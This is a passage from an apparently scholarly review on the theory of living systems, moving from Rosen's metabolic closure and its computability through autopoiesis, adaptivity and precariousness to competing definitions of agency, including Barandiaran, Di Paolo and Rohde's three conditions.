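With this solution, however, a computer can never work out what f does to A. It must first evaluate f, which expands into an expression that begins with f, and so on forever, so it never reaches a metabolism that does anything. In the standard models of the lambda calculus, such a term counts as undefined, and the equations hold because f, B and Φ all equal the same undefined element. Mossio and colleagues offer the solution only as an existence proof, and say that there are unlimited others, some of which may make biological sense. They also suggest that Rosen's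 proof might be correct if "computable" covers only programs that always halt, but reply that computability theory can't do without programs that don't halt.

A much easier solution, which doesn't need this reply, uses three one-line functions that ignore their inputs: f returns B, B returns Φ, and Φ returns f. Then fA = B, ΦB = f and Bf = Φ, and every call halts at once. If closure to efficient causation means only that these three equations hold, it is trivially computable. But these functions don't make one another in any interesting sense, because all three were defined in the file from the start and each call only returns one that already existed.

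Some of Rosen's defenders argue instead that his loop is *impredicative*, meaning that it defines a thing in terms of a collection that includes it, and that impredicative definitions aren't computable. Mossio and colleagues deny both claims. Rosen's equations define terms in terms of each other, which is ordinary recursion. And programming languages already build on System F, an impredicative logic in which every program halts. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had used the argument in 2006, withdrew the supposed connection between impredicativity and uncomputability two years later.

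### Expressing, simulating and realising the closure

Much of the dispute over whether Rosen's closure can be computed comes from treating three questions as one: whether a formalism can express the closure, whether a program can simulate a closed system, and whether a running program can itself be a closed system.

Rosen's equations and the lambda calculus both express the closure. Simulating it is harder to do well, because a simulation that takes the enzymes as given, as many models of metabolism do, leaves out the closure. But it is possible, and *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) describes an implementation of a simple (M,R)-system that has to make the catalysts it needs.

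*Closing the Loop* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2024) starts instead from a revision of Rosen's theory by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, which separates the machinery that makes a part from the instructions for making it, much as a ribosome is separate from the messenger RNA it reads. This separation removes the need to read repair maps backwards. The paper adds sensors, responses and time scales, and represents the system as a swarm of small automata that exchange messages. Each automaton's memory counts how often a catalyst has worked, and after a set number of uses the catalyst reaches a "death" state. When an automaton in the state "material A" meets one in the state "metabolic catalyst", the result is product B and a catalyst with one more use on its count. Other meetings renew the metabolism and the repair system.

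López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a single automaton couldn't do this, because it would have to rewrite its own rules as it ran. But they accept that communicating automata can't compute more than a Turing machine can, so one ordinary computer can simulate them all. Their equivalence is therefore good evidence against Rosen's claim about simulation. It is weaker evidence about self-production, because the modellers supply the tables of permitted meetings and no automaton makes them. López-Díaz and Gershenson also don't work out how many automata a whole cell would take.

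Mossio and colleagues largely agree with Rosen about realisation. A Turing machine has one efficient cause, its reading head, and no program running on a machine that people have built produces that machine's head. A simulation turns the producers of the original system into data that the head moves around. López-Díaz and Gershenson also distinguish simulation from realisation, and they propose building physical automata that measure and act on their surroundings.

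Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend a more general version. They argue that what a physical system computes depends on an observer's choices about what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to interpret it, and that a computational description, however accurate, is not the thing it describes. They reject the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness, which they tie to metabolism and self-organisation. If they are right, a simulated cell doesn't metabolise. That doesn't support Rosen's theorem, because a simulation of a storm can be accurate without producing any rain. A robot that built and replaced its own processors might be closed to efficient causation in the physical sense while a separate computer simulated it. The limit concerns what present computers physically produce, and it gives no reason to think that the behaviour of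 closed systems is uncomputable.

### Programs in a flask

The three one-line functions never wear out or build anything new. In the 1990s, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss designed an artificial chemistry, AlChemy, that has both decay and construction. Its molecules are expressions in the lambda calculus. At each step, the program picks two at random, applies one to the other, simplifies the result and adds it to the mixture. Then it removes a molecule at random, so the total stays constant. A kind of molecule lasts only if these collisions keep making it, and self-maintaining collections emerge. Some expressions would never finish computing, so the program limits the number of simplification steps.

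*First Steps towards Categorical Algebraic Artificial Chemistry* (Pratt-Johns, St. Clere Smithe and colleagues, 2026) generalises the simplest version. Its construction, Flask, takes any system of objects with suitable algebraic operations, plus a rule for collisions, and returns a Markov chain. For instance, the objects might be the elements of a group (a set with an invertible multiplication), and the rule might replace two colliding elements with their product. Flask also turns structure-preserving maps between algebras into maps between the corresponding Markov chains, so researchers can compare chemistries precisely.

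Flask represents time and turnover better than Rosen's algebra does, but it can't represent a boundary either. Its state records how many molecules of each kind there are, but not where they are. A membrane would have to make some collisions less likely than others, and Flask picks the molecules that collide uniformly at random.

### Constraints that have to be maintained

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, think Rosen put closure in the right place, among the efficient causes, but left it too abstract for anyone to find those causes in a real organism. Their replacement is the *constraint*. Something is a constraint on a process, at a given time scale, if it meets two conditions:

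1. The process goes differently because of it.
2. The features that make the difference stay the same while the process runs.

An enzyme counts as a constraint during the reaction it speeds up because it changes only briefly when it binds a molecule and has recovered by the end. Over days, it falls apart and the cell has to replace it. Blood vessels likewise count as a constraint on the flow of oxygen, although the body rebuilds them over longer periods.

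Constraints bring thermodynamics back into the account, since they steer the flow of matter and energy through an organism without being used up by it. The heart seems to be a counterexample because it gives energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that this energy comes from chemicals in the heart muscle cells, which do get used up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns that energy into a pumping motion and is much the same after a beat as before it.

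One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that makes or repairs the features the first one needs. For example, an enzyme depends on the ribosomes and messenger RNA that help make it. The dependence is direct, roughly, when it is on the last step in making the feature. A set of constraints is closed when each depends directly on another in the set, each helps maintain another, and the set doesn't split into two closed sets.

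Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints. C₂, C₃ and C₄ maintain one another and make up the closed system. C₅ is excluded because nothing in the network maintains it, although it helps to maintain others. C₁ is excluded because it maintains none of the others, although it depends on some of them. The catalyst of the 1974 model is excluded for the same reason as C₅. That leaves only the membrane, which can't form a closed set alone.

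Unless all its time scales are equal, a closed set must also include some constraints that act faster than the processes that maintain them and others that act more slowly. This is because the differences between the time scale at which each constraint acts and the time scale of the process that maintains it add up to zero around a ring of constraints. For example, cells make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase faster than the enzyme helps to mineralise bone, while many other constraints act faster than the processes that replace them.

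The definition excludes some loops that a looser idea of closure would include. One is the water cycle, where clouds and rivers are stages of a single flow and don't maintain one another as constraints. The ground and the sun do constrain the flow, but the flow doesn't produce them. The three one-line functions are also excluded, because nothing in them degrades and so nothing needs maintaining.

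Closure of constraints is also meant to define an organism's boundary, by membership in the closed set rather than by a surface. The membrane is part of the organism if it is one of the constraints. But organisms depend on each other, so a group in which some people hunt and others cook might count as one organism. Montévil and Mossio avoid this by classing the dependence on hunting as indirect, because cooking comes in between. They say that they give no theoretical justification for the importance of direct dependence, although the boundary depends heavily on it. They also ascribe closure only to the largest closed set in the available description, so discovering another dependence may enlarge the organism even though nothing in it has changed.

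In *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, Sarti and Citti (2026) reintroduce a spatial boundary. They describe a body by a quantity φ that varies from place to place, and the body's edge lies wherever φ crosses a threshold. One differential equation governs φ inside the edge and another governs it outside, so the edge depends on the solution and also determines which equation applies where. They define closure as a solution that this arrangement leaves unchanged. Ice around a cold pipe in water seems to satisfy the same condition, although the ice doesn't make the pipe that keeps it frozen. Heat spreads by one equation in the ice and another in the water, and the ice ends where the temperature crosses the freezing point.

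## Separating self-production from cognition and adaptive behaviour, 1992 to 2005

A bacterium that makes all its own enzymes and repairs its membrane will still starve if it stays where there is no sugar. Closure describes how such a cell is put together, but not what it does when food runs short. To explain that behaviour, researchers went back to an older idea from cybernetics, that an organism has to keep certain quantities within limits.

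### Staying within limits

Ashby called these quantities, such as body temperature and blood acidity, *essential variables*. If each essential variable xᵢ has a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ, the *viability region* is the set of states in which aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i. Ashby also built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own wiring at random whenever one of its needles swung too far, and kept doing so until the needles settled. Bich and Arnellos stress how little the homeostat resembles a cell, since its parts were permanent and it stayed at rest until disturbed. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter nicknamed it *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine.

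A system can be inside its viability region and still be certain to die. A hiker with one day's water who is walking towards a well three days away is alive and within every limit, but won't be for long. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul describe a method for dividing a viability region into states from which the system persists and states from which it will die within a finite time.

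In 1992 Paul Bourgine and Varela wrote the introduction to the proceedings of the first European conference on artificial life. According to the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, they traced the field back to cybernetics and cited the homeostat. Varela had suggested in 1979 that viability and autopoiesis were equivalent. According to Beer and colleagues, he and Bourgine instead proposed in 1992 that the two were closely related, with viability setting the bounds within which an organisation keeps operating. On this view, a bacterium's upper temperature limit is the point at which heat stops its network of production.

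Bourgine and Varela defined closure very broadly, calling a system's operation closed if "the results of its action remain within the system". Adding whole numbers meets this definition, because the sum of two whole numbers is always a whole number, but the numbers don't produce one another. Bich and Arnellos therefore warn against confusing this kind of closure with the closure of a living thing.

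Most models of viability get their limits from the modeller, who might declare a simulated cell dead when some concentration falls below a chosen value. Beer and colleagues call such a limit *extrinsic*. An *intrinsic* limit lies where the system's own processes stop holding it together. With an extrinsic limit, the equation dx/dt = f(x) still applies past the limit, so the "dead" cell would continue if the programmer didn't stop it. Intrinsic limits are much harder to find. Beer and colleagues work one out for a small moving pattern in a cellular automaton, and they say their paper is the first to do so for any emergent individual.

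### A system that exists in only part of its state space

Bourgine and Stewart (2004) included the limit in the description of the system. They started from a three-dimensional model of a minimal cell, whose membrane is a closed surface. In the two-dimensional model of 1974, the membrane was a ring, and one missing link turned it into an open chain. A closed surface that loses a piece has a hole but remains a single surface, so the number of holes can rise and fall without splitting the membrane. But von Kamp's objection that a broken wall is no boundary would still apply.

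From this model they drew the thesis that an autopoietic system is a *random dynamical system* defined only within its own autopoietic domain. In a random dynamical system, chance contributes to each change of state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, ωₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at time t and ωₜ is the random event at that step, such as which piece of membrane decays. Bourgine and Stewart apply f only while the organisation exists, whereas such a function usually applies to every state one can write down. After the cell bursts, its molecules still have positions and speeds, but the cell no longer has a state.

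In a toy version with invented numbers, a cell's state is its number of holes, and the cell bursts when a third hole opens. At each step there is a 1% chance that a new hole opens and, if the membrane already has a hole, a 1% chance that the cell repairs one. An intact cell then lasts 600 steps on average, a cell with one hole 500, and a cell with two holes 300. Without repair, an intact cell would last only 300. The rule is defined only for cells with zero, one or two holes.

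Bourgine and Stewart also revised the definition of autopoiesis. They kept the circular process in which a network makes the components that renew it, but replaced Maturana and Varela's requirement that the network mark out a region of space with a requirement that it regulate "the boundary conditions necessary for its ongoing existence". A membrane is an obvious way to do this, but the new wording allows others. It also attributes regulation to the system itself, whereas the 1972 essay had assigned it to the observer's description.

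### Cognition without self-production, and the reverse

Maturana had equated living with cognition. Bourgine and Stewart instead define a system as cognitive exactly when what it senses triggers particular actions that keep it within its limits of viability. They define cognition without reference to production and autopoiesis without reference to sensing, so they conclude that a system can have either property without the other.

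The toy cell is autopoietic but not cognitive, provided that its repairs are just loose pieces of membrane drifting into holes. It has no sensors and does not change its surroundings or its position in them. To keep autopoiesis and cognition distinct, "action" has to mean something that changes the surroundings or the system's relation to them. If a hole counted as an input and plugging it as an action, every membrane that repairs itself would be cognitive, and the distinction would start to disappear again.

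A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is an example of the reverse. It makes none of its own parts, but a voltage reading triggers a particular movement that keeps the charge above zero. But a thermostat seems to qualify too, because a temperature reading triggers heating that keeps a room within limits. One could exclude the thermostat by requiring that the viability constraint concern the system's own survival, but the vacuum cleaner doesn't obviously pass that test either, because a flat battery stops it without destroying it.

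A bacterium swimming towards sugar is both autopoietic and cognitive. Bourgine and Stewart consider these properties deeply related because both concern the conditions at the system's boundary. The bacterium's chemistry maintains the membrane, and its swimming changes what the membrane is in contact with. Bourgine (2010) later argued that characterising life requires cognition as well as autopoiesis, which contradicts Maturana and Varela's claim that autopoiesis alone was enough.

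Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, had already separated behaviour from self-production inside a single organism. A system has what he calls "behavioural adaptive autonomy" when it keeps its essential variables within viability limits by modulating its interaction with the environment, through processes decoupled from the metabolism that builds its body. The nervous system is the natural example. A fly can change direction without making new proteins, although it needs its metabolism to keep its neurons alive.

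### Why surviving is not enough for better and worse

An observer can calculate that two holes halve the toy cell's life expectancy and are therefore clearly worse than none. But the cell with two holes is exactly as autopoietic as the intact one, and nothing in it responds to the difference.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) used this to criticize Varela's later work. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela had proposed that autopoiesis explains *sense-making*, meaning that things in the world matter to an organism as good or bad for its continued existence. Di Paolo replied that self-production supports only one distinction, between what the organism survives and what destroys it. If a bacterium can survive in two different sugar concentrations, autopoiesis can't explain why one is better for it than the other. Illness and fatigue are also hard to explain this way,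 because a sick or tired animal is still alive. Norms that come in degrees require a further capacity, which Di Paolo called *adaptivity*.

Gaul quotes his definition in full. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its states and its relation to the environment. When its state is close enough to the boundary of viability, two things follow:

1. The system distinguishes between tendencies that will bring its state nearer to the boundary and tendencies that will take it away, and acts on the difference.
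2. As a result, it turns tendencies towards the boundary into tendencies away from it, or at least shifts them in that direction, so that future states don't reach the boundary with "outward velocity".

An adaptive system has to respond to how far its present state is from the nearest limit and to whether that distance is growing or shrinking. A patient with a temperature of 35 °C is in more danger if they are cooling down than if they are warming up.

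### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Suppose that a bacterium's only essential variable is its store of energy, and that m is the amount it has above the minimum. It gains energy in proportion to the local sugar concentration s and spends it at a constant rate:

dm/dt = 2s − 10

The bacterium breaks even at s = 5. At s = 7 it gains 4 units per unit of time, and at s = 4 it loses 2, so a store of 20 units lasts 10 units of time. A bacterium that can only drift has the same organisation at s = 4 as at s = 7 until its store runs out.

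A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, so on average the cell moves up the gradient. If it gets from s = 4 to s = 7 within 10 units of time, its shrinking margin starts to grow before the cell reaches its limit, as Di Paolo's definition requires.

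Whether the bacterium meets the first condition is less clear. It responds to whether s is rising, but its survival depends on whether m is rising, so the sugar gradient is a proxy. When s has risen to 3, the bacterium is still losing energy but keeps going, and when s has fallen to 9, it is gaining energy but tumbles more. Beer and colleagues report earlier work in which agents stayed viable by sensing an adequate proxy for an essential variable, though the behaviour may be more fragile. They also question whether a system could ever sense its viability boundary, since the boundary can depend on conditions beyond the system's sensing range. A strict reading of "distinguishes" would exclude any bacterium that swims by its receptors alone. On a looser reading, the bacterium is adaptive as long as s usually changes in the same direction as m.

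Gaul makes a more basic objection: an intrinsic viability limit already takes into account everything the system can do, including its regulation. If the toy cell repairs holes five times as fast whenever it has two of them, an intact cell lasts 1,400 steps on average instead of 600. The faster repair does not move this cell away from death, because the 600 figure belongs to a different cell, which an observer gets by removing the faster repair from this one. Gaul concludes that adaptivity is only a class of behaviour, in which a system avoids situations where an observer judges that it would otherwise have died.

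The logic is right, but its consequences are less serious than Gaul suggests. Biologists can delete the gene for a receptor and see whether the altered bacterium starves where the normal one finds food. This compares two real bacteria, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone describes them.

Gaul and Di Paolo disagree more sharply about mistakes. Gaul holds that low nutrient levels are bad from the perspective of *E. coli* because it avoids them. Suppose a chemical fits the sugar receptor but the cell can't digest it, so the bacterium swims towards the chemical and starves. By Gaul's standard the chemical is good for the bacterium, and only an observer can call the behaviour maladaptive. Di Paolo's standard counts the behaviour as a mistake, because the bacterium is getting closer to the limit of what it can survive. Di Paolo's account is better on this point, because an account of norms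 should allow an organism to be mistaken about what is good for it.

Gaul nevertheless agrees that autopoiesis doesn't explain everything adaptivity was meant to explain. He thinks autopoiesis is enough to give a system a meaningful perspective on the world, since the system sorts disturbances by how it responds to them. But he says it doesn't account for the difference between absorbing nearby food and searching for food. He suggests measuring that difference by how much a system's ways of interacting change with its internal state.

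### Parts that fall apart

A programmer could simulate the bacterium with a single stored number called "energy" and a rule for moving towards food. The simulated forager could respond to how far its energy actually was from zero, and so meet Di Paolo's definition better than *E. coli* does. But if the number reached zero, the forager would continue to exist unless the programmer had written a line to delete it.

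It lacks *precariousness*. By Di Paolo's 2009 definition, which Bich and Arnellos quote, a system's processes are in precarious circumstances when, taken separately, they "tend to run down or extinguish in the absence of the organization" of the whole, even though the physical situation is otherwise equivalent. One can test for this by removing the rest of the system, leaving the surroundings as they were, and seeing whether the process continues. A protein that pumps ions across a bacterium's membrane stops when the cell no longer supplies it with energy, and eventually it breaks down. By contrast, the forager's stored number stays in memory after the programmer has deleted every rule that used it.

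Computers also need electricity, and their chips wear out, but the forager does nothing to keep the power on, so this fragility is unrelated to its organisation. A self-repairing robot is a harder case because it does maintain itself. Bich and Arnellos reply that such a robot repairs damage caused from outside, whereas the components of an autopoietic system constantly degrade and transform even when undisturbed. A robot would be much closer to a cell if its parts decayed within hours and it had to keep making new ones.

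Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divided precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. A bacterium plausibly has all three: the whole cell can disintegrate, its individual processes can fail without the others, and it needs a constant flow of energy to stay in its improbable state. Beer and Di Paolo illustrated each kind with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton.

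They characterise each kind of fragility by which aspects of a system are *hardwired* into its definition and which are *emergent*. Hardwired aspects can't fail, because the model can't represent their failure. Emergent ones disintegrate unless something maintains them. In the 1974 model, the membrane is emergent and can break, but the catalyst is hardwired and lasts for ever. The forager is entirely hardwired. The distinction also exposes a loophole in Bourgine and Stewart's thesis, because a modeller can declare any equation undefined beyond some line. The limit is intrinsic only if the system is made of something simpler that remains after the system has gone.

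A drawback is that precariousness then depends on the level of description. The links of the 1974 model are hardwired units with a fixed chance of decay. In a more detailed simulation they would be clusters of atoms, and their decay would be emergent too.

*Pregnant Agencies* differs from some other enactive work in not putting decay at the centre. It points out that everything far from equilibrium tends to decay, and traces the precariousness of organisms to a tension between producing themselves and keeping themselves distinct. A cell has to keep acting to resolve this tension, because it would dissolve into its surroundings if it were completely open to them and run out of materials if it were completely sealed.

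### Whether the original theory already covered this

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call the label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading, because the main developments since the original theory extend it and perhaps depart from it. Defenders of Maturana and Varela can reply that the original theory was more complete than this suggests.

Bich and Arnellos make a good case that the original definition of autopoiesis already includes precariousness, because the components that the network regenerates are molecules, or behave like molecules, and so degrade.

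The case is weaker on adaptivity. Maturana and Varela's 1972 essay described autopoietic systems as continually compensating for disturbances, but compensation is broader than adaptivity as Di Paolo defines it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar as its store runs down compensates for a shortage, but a larger energy store does too. In the example above, a bacterium with a margin of 100 instead of 20 survives at s = 4 for 50 units of time instead of 10, without detecting anything or changing what it does. Di Paolo's definition covers only the swimming, so an autopoietic system can compensate for disturbances without being adaptive.

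Bich and Arnellos say that autopoietic systems can in principle contain mechanisms for actively dealing with the environment, but that the theory left those mechanisms largely undeveloped. They find more on the subject in the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who in the 1960s described organisms as closed cycles of processes that also actively look for food and reorganise themselves in response to what they encounter.

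Some critics reject the extension because it adds graded norms. *Living systems* compares the autopoietic and enactive approaches on whether biology should use the language of purpose and value, and includes Di Paolo among the enactivists it criticises. Maturana and Varela had called living systems purposeless, so a strict follower of the 1972 essay would not see the absence of graded norms as a gap. They could accept every fact about the swimming bacterium, including what happens when biologists remove its receptors, and still deny that any of it is good or bad for the bacterium.

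## Reviews of agent definitions and the three conditions of 2009

While Varela and others were working out what a cell needs besides self-production, computer scientists had begun to call many of their programs agents. Most used the word for software that does a job unsupervised, such as a program that sorts email by importance. Roboticists, biologists and philosophers applied it to other things, and by the mid-1990s there were enough definitions to survey.

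### Agents and payroll programs

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, report a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses mainstream AI. They separate a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

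- Autonomy: it runs without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

In the stronger notion, designers also describe or build the system in terms usually reserved for people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings connect this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, whose behaviour one can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. However, almost anything qualifies. They quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to.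 This description isn't useful, because we already know how a switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires beliefs and desires.

That excludes the switch, but it makes agency depend on how much the person describing the system knows, so an electrician and a toddler could reasonably disagree about the switch. Wooldridge and Jennings also cite a 1990 master's thesis by Shardlow, who looked in cognitive science for whatever else agents might have in common and concluded that this "admits no unified account within cognitive science".

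Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions and tested each by asking whether it would count a payroll program as an agent, which they were sure it was not. The definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook was the easiest to refute, because it covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If receiving input is perceiving and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. An IBM white paper required "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would have that.

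Under Franklin and Graesser's own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it stops after each run. A spell checker that corrects mistakes as somebody types might qualify. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat does, remarking that "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes."

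The definition does not clearly exclude the payroll program. If the program stores each employee's running tax total and reads it back the next month, its output affects its later input, unless the file of totals counts as part of the program. The definition does not specify where a program ends or how many agents it contains. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that maintains a Unix file system and has separate parts for wandering through the files, compressing them, backing them up and going to sleep when the system is busy. They count Sumpy as both one agent and several, because each part senses and acts for itself.

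### Definitions side by side

Other fields had similar difficulties. The table compares the definitions by Russell and Norvig and by Franklin and Graesser with four others. Pattie Maes, a pioneer of software agents at MIT, wrote one, and Beer based another on his work on simulated and robotic behaviour. The other two are by the biologist Stuart Kauffman and by the philosophers Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker.

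| Definition | An agent is something that... | Undefined words |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | one can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors | perceiving, acting, environment |
| Maes (1994) | tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment | trying, goal |
| Beer (1995) | has a body and pursues internal or external goals by its own actions, in long-term interaction with its environment | goal, own action |
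| Franklin and Graesser (1996) | senses and acts on its environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda | sensing, acting, agenda |
| Kauffman (2000) | can act on its own behalf in an environment | acting, own behalf |
| Christensen and Hooker (2000) | engages in goal-directed interaction with its environment under norms | goal, norm |

Applying any of these definitions to a doubtful case requires already knowing what an action or a goal is. Defining an action as what an agent does, as opposed to what merely happens to it, is circular. Philosophers have an account of action that avoids this circularity. According to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), they understand agency as the exercise of a capacity to act, and are concerned with intentions and with causation by the agent's mental states. But if agency requires mental states, a bacterium is an agent only if it has a mind, and that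 would be hard to establish before investigating why it swims.

### Who draws the boundary

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to define an agent without presupposing any of these words. They began with the idea, common to the earlier definitions, of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they took three conditions, which they called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

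*Individuality* requires that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because it suits somebody to group them. Gravity holds the planets and the sun together, and mechanical linkages hold a clock together, so those groupings have some physical basis. But whether the winding key is part of the clock still depends on what somebody wants from a clock. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, robots too usually count as individuals because their parts are joined together and a designer judges the whole by its performance.

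Their main argument is a regress. If every agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, then the observer, being an agent too, needs another observer, and so on without end. The regress stops only if some system can draw its own boundary without an observer. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people give an artefact its identity, whereas an organism's identity is its own.

The argument shows that some agents must set their own boundaries, because not every agent can get its boundary from another, but it doesn't show that all agents must, which is the conclusion needed. If people set their own boundaries, they can also decide where a robot ends, and the regress stops with the people. The argument does exclude any definition of agency that mentions an observer, because such a definition uses one agent to explain another. The observer could still be replaced with a fixed procedure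 that a computer could run on a description of the system, provided that choosing the procedure didn't require an observer.

### The diver and the cliff

An individual can exchange matter and energy with its surroundings without doing anything. *Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be an active source of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues consider two ways of measuring this and reject both as general criteria.

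One way to distinguish what a system does from what happens to it is to ask where the energy comes from. A cell spends its own energy when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when water floods in and bursts it. This test fails for a gliding bird. The wind supplies nearly all the energy, but the bird steers with small wing movements, and most people would call gliding an action.

The other is to look for statistical influence, by checking whether changes in the system regularly come before changes in the environment. Their counterexample is two people going over a cliff into the sea, one diving and the other falling. After the first split second, gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the statistics would hardly distinguish them without a large sample of nearly identical jumps. The usual measures also tend to assume that the statistics stay constant over time and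 that the system is only weakly nonlinear, which is often false of organisms.

Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call *modulation*. The agent changes some of the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. They write this as three equations:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. Q is the set of all conditions and constraints on their coupling, including constraints inside each of them. The first two equations are symmetrical because the changes in S and E each depend on both states. The third is asymmetrical because the change in p, a subset of the conditions in Q, depends only on the agent's state. This change occurs only during a limited interval T.

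The diver's case is easier to follow with numbers. Let v be the diver's upward speed in metres per second, and let p be 1 while the ledge supports the diver and 0 afterwards. Ignoring air resistance and the upward push of the jump,

dv/dt = −9.8(1 − p).

While p is 1, the ledge cancels gravity and the diver stays still. The diver's leg muscles then change p to 0, and from a height of 10 metres the diver reaches the water about 1.4 seconds later at 14 metres per second. If a gust blows somebody off the same ledge, they fall by the same equation and hit the water at the same speed, but in that case E changed p. The diver acts only during the jump, and the laws of physics determine the fall. The same leg movement in the middle of a field would produce only a hop, so its effect depends on the rest of Q.

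Asymmetry is the only one of the three conditions given equations. The equations start with S and E already separated, so anyone who uses them must already have settled individuality. They also contain nothing that makes one state better than another for S, so they can't express a norm.

Even asymmetry is only partly formalised. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a parameter that the agent changes or as another variable. In the example, the modeller could treat contact with the ledge as part of E and give it its own equation, and the special third equation would disappear. They reply in advance that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are *non-holonomic*, meaning roughly that they cannot be integrated into ordinary relations between variables. But they still list the problem as unsolved. The third equation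 is also easy to satisfy. A thermostat satisfies it because a metal strip (S) bends and closes a switch (p), which changes how the heater affects the room, so only individuality and normativity can exclude the thermostat.

### Norms and five test cases

The spasms of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the asymmetry condition because they come from the person's own body, but nobody calls them actions. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the spasms lack *normativity*, which requires a system to regulate its interactions according to a norm that it can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find food, for example, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The norm must also belong to the system itself, so an observer's wish for the system to do well isn't enough.

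They trace such norms to precariousness. A cell ought to do certain things because it would otherwise fall apart, and this holds regardless of any observer. They treat "norm" and "goal" as equivalent in minimal cases. They also apply all three conditions to five examples.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container imposes its limits | No | No | No |
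| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself | No: its organisation doesn't drive the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes: the body powers the movement | No: no internal norm directs it | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: the kitten's temperature stays within viable limits | No |
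| Bacterium swimming by a mechanism tied to its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes: the swimming serves its self-maintenance | Yes |

The osmosis and kitten examples fail only the asymmetry condition, and the tremor example fails only the normativity condition. No example could fail only the individuality condition, because Barandiaran and colleagues regard individuality as a precondition of the other two.

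Their "yes" for osmosis is surprising because they introduced the condition as one about regulation, and the flow satisfies the norm only because it happens to be good for the cell. Their "no" for the kitten applies only to being warmed. If the kitten cries and its mother comes back, the kitten has changed the coupling and may well be an agent in that interaction.

The swimming bacterium meets all three conditions without knowing where it is. Barandiaran and colleagues note that it senses only concentrations rising and falling over time, and that only an observer can see its position in a spatial gradient. The bacterium therefore doesn't need a map or any idea of a destination to have a norm of its own.

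### The full definition

A list of conditions allows one to judge cases, but Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe the kind of organisation that produces all three properties. In brief, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment, according to norms set by its own conditions of viability. The full version defines a system S as an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if it meets two requirements:

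1. S is an open autonomous system.
   - It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Isolated from the network, any of them would tend to run down.
   - Its environment consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which in turn depend on E.
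2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - It alters the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - The alteration contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up S.

The network in the first requirement is operationally closed in Varela's sense, and also precarious. Barandiaran and colleagues left out self-production and the self-made boundary so that the definition would cover patterns of brain activity, habits and social practices as well as metabolism. They hold that being alive is enough for agency under conditions that call for regulation, but isn't necessary.

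Dropping the boundary clause makes it harder to tell an agent from its environment. A beaver's dam would wash away without the beaver's repairs, and the beaver depends on the pond behind the dam. By the first requirement, then, maintaining the dam seems to belong to the beaver as much as its heartbeat does. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that recurrently depend on an agent should count as part of it. The clause about the environment also needs revision. Taken literally, it excludes the sun from a plant's environment, because the plant has no effect on the sun.

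### A robot and a gliding bird

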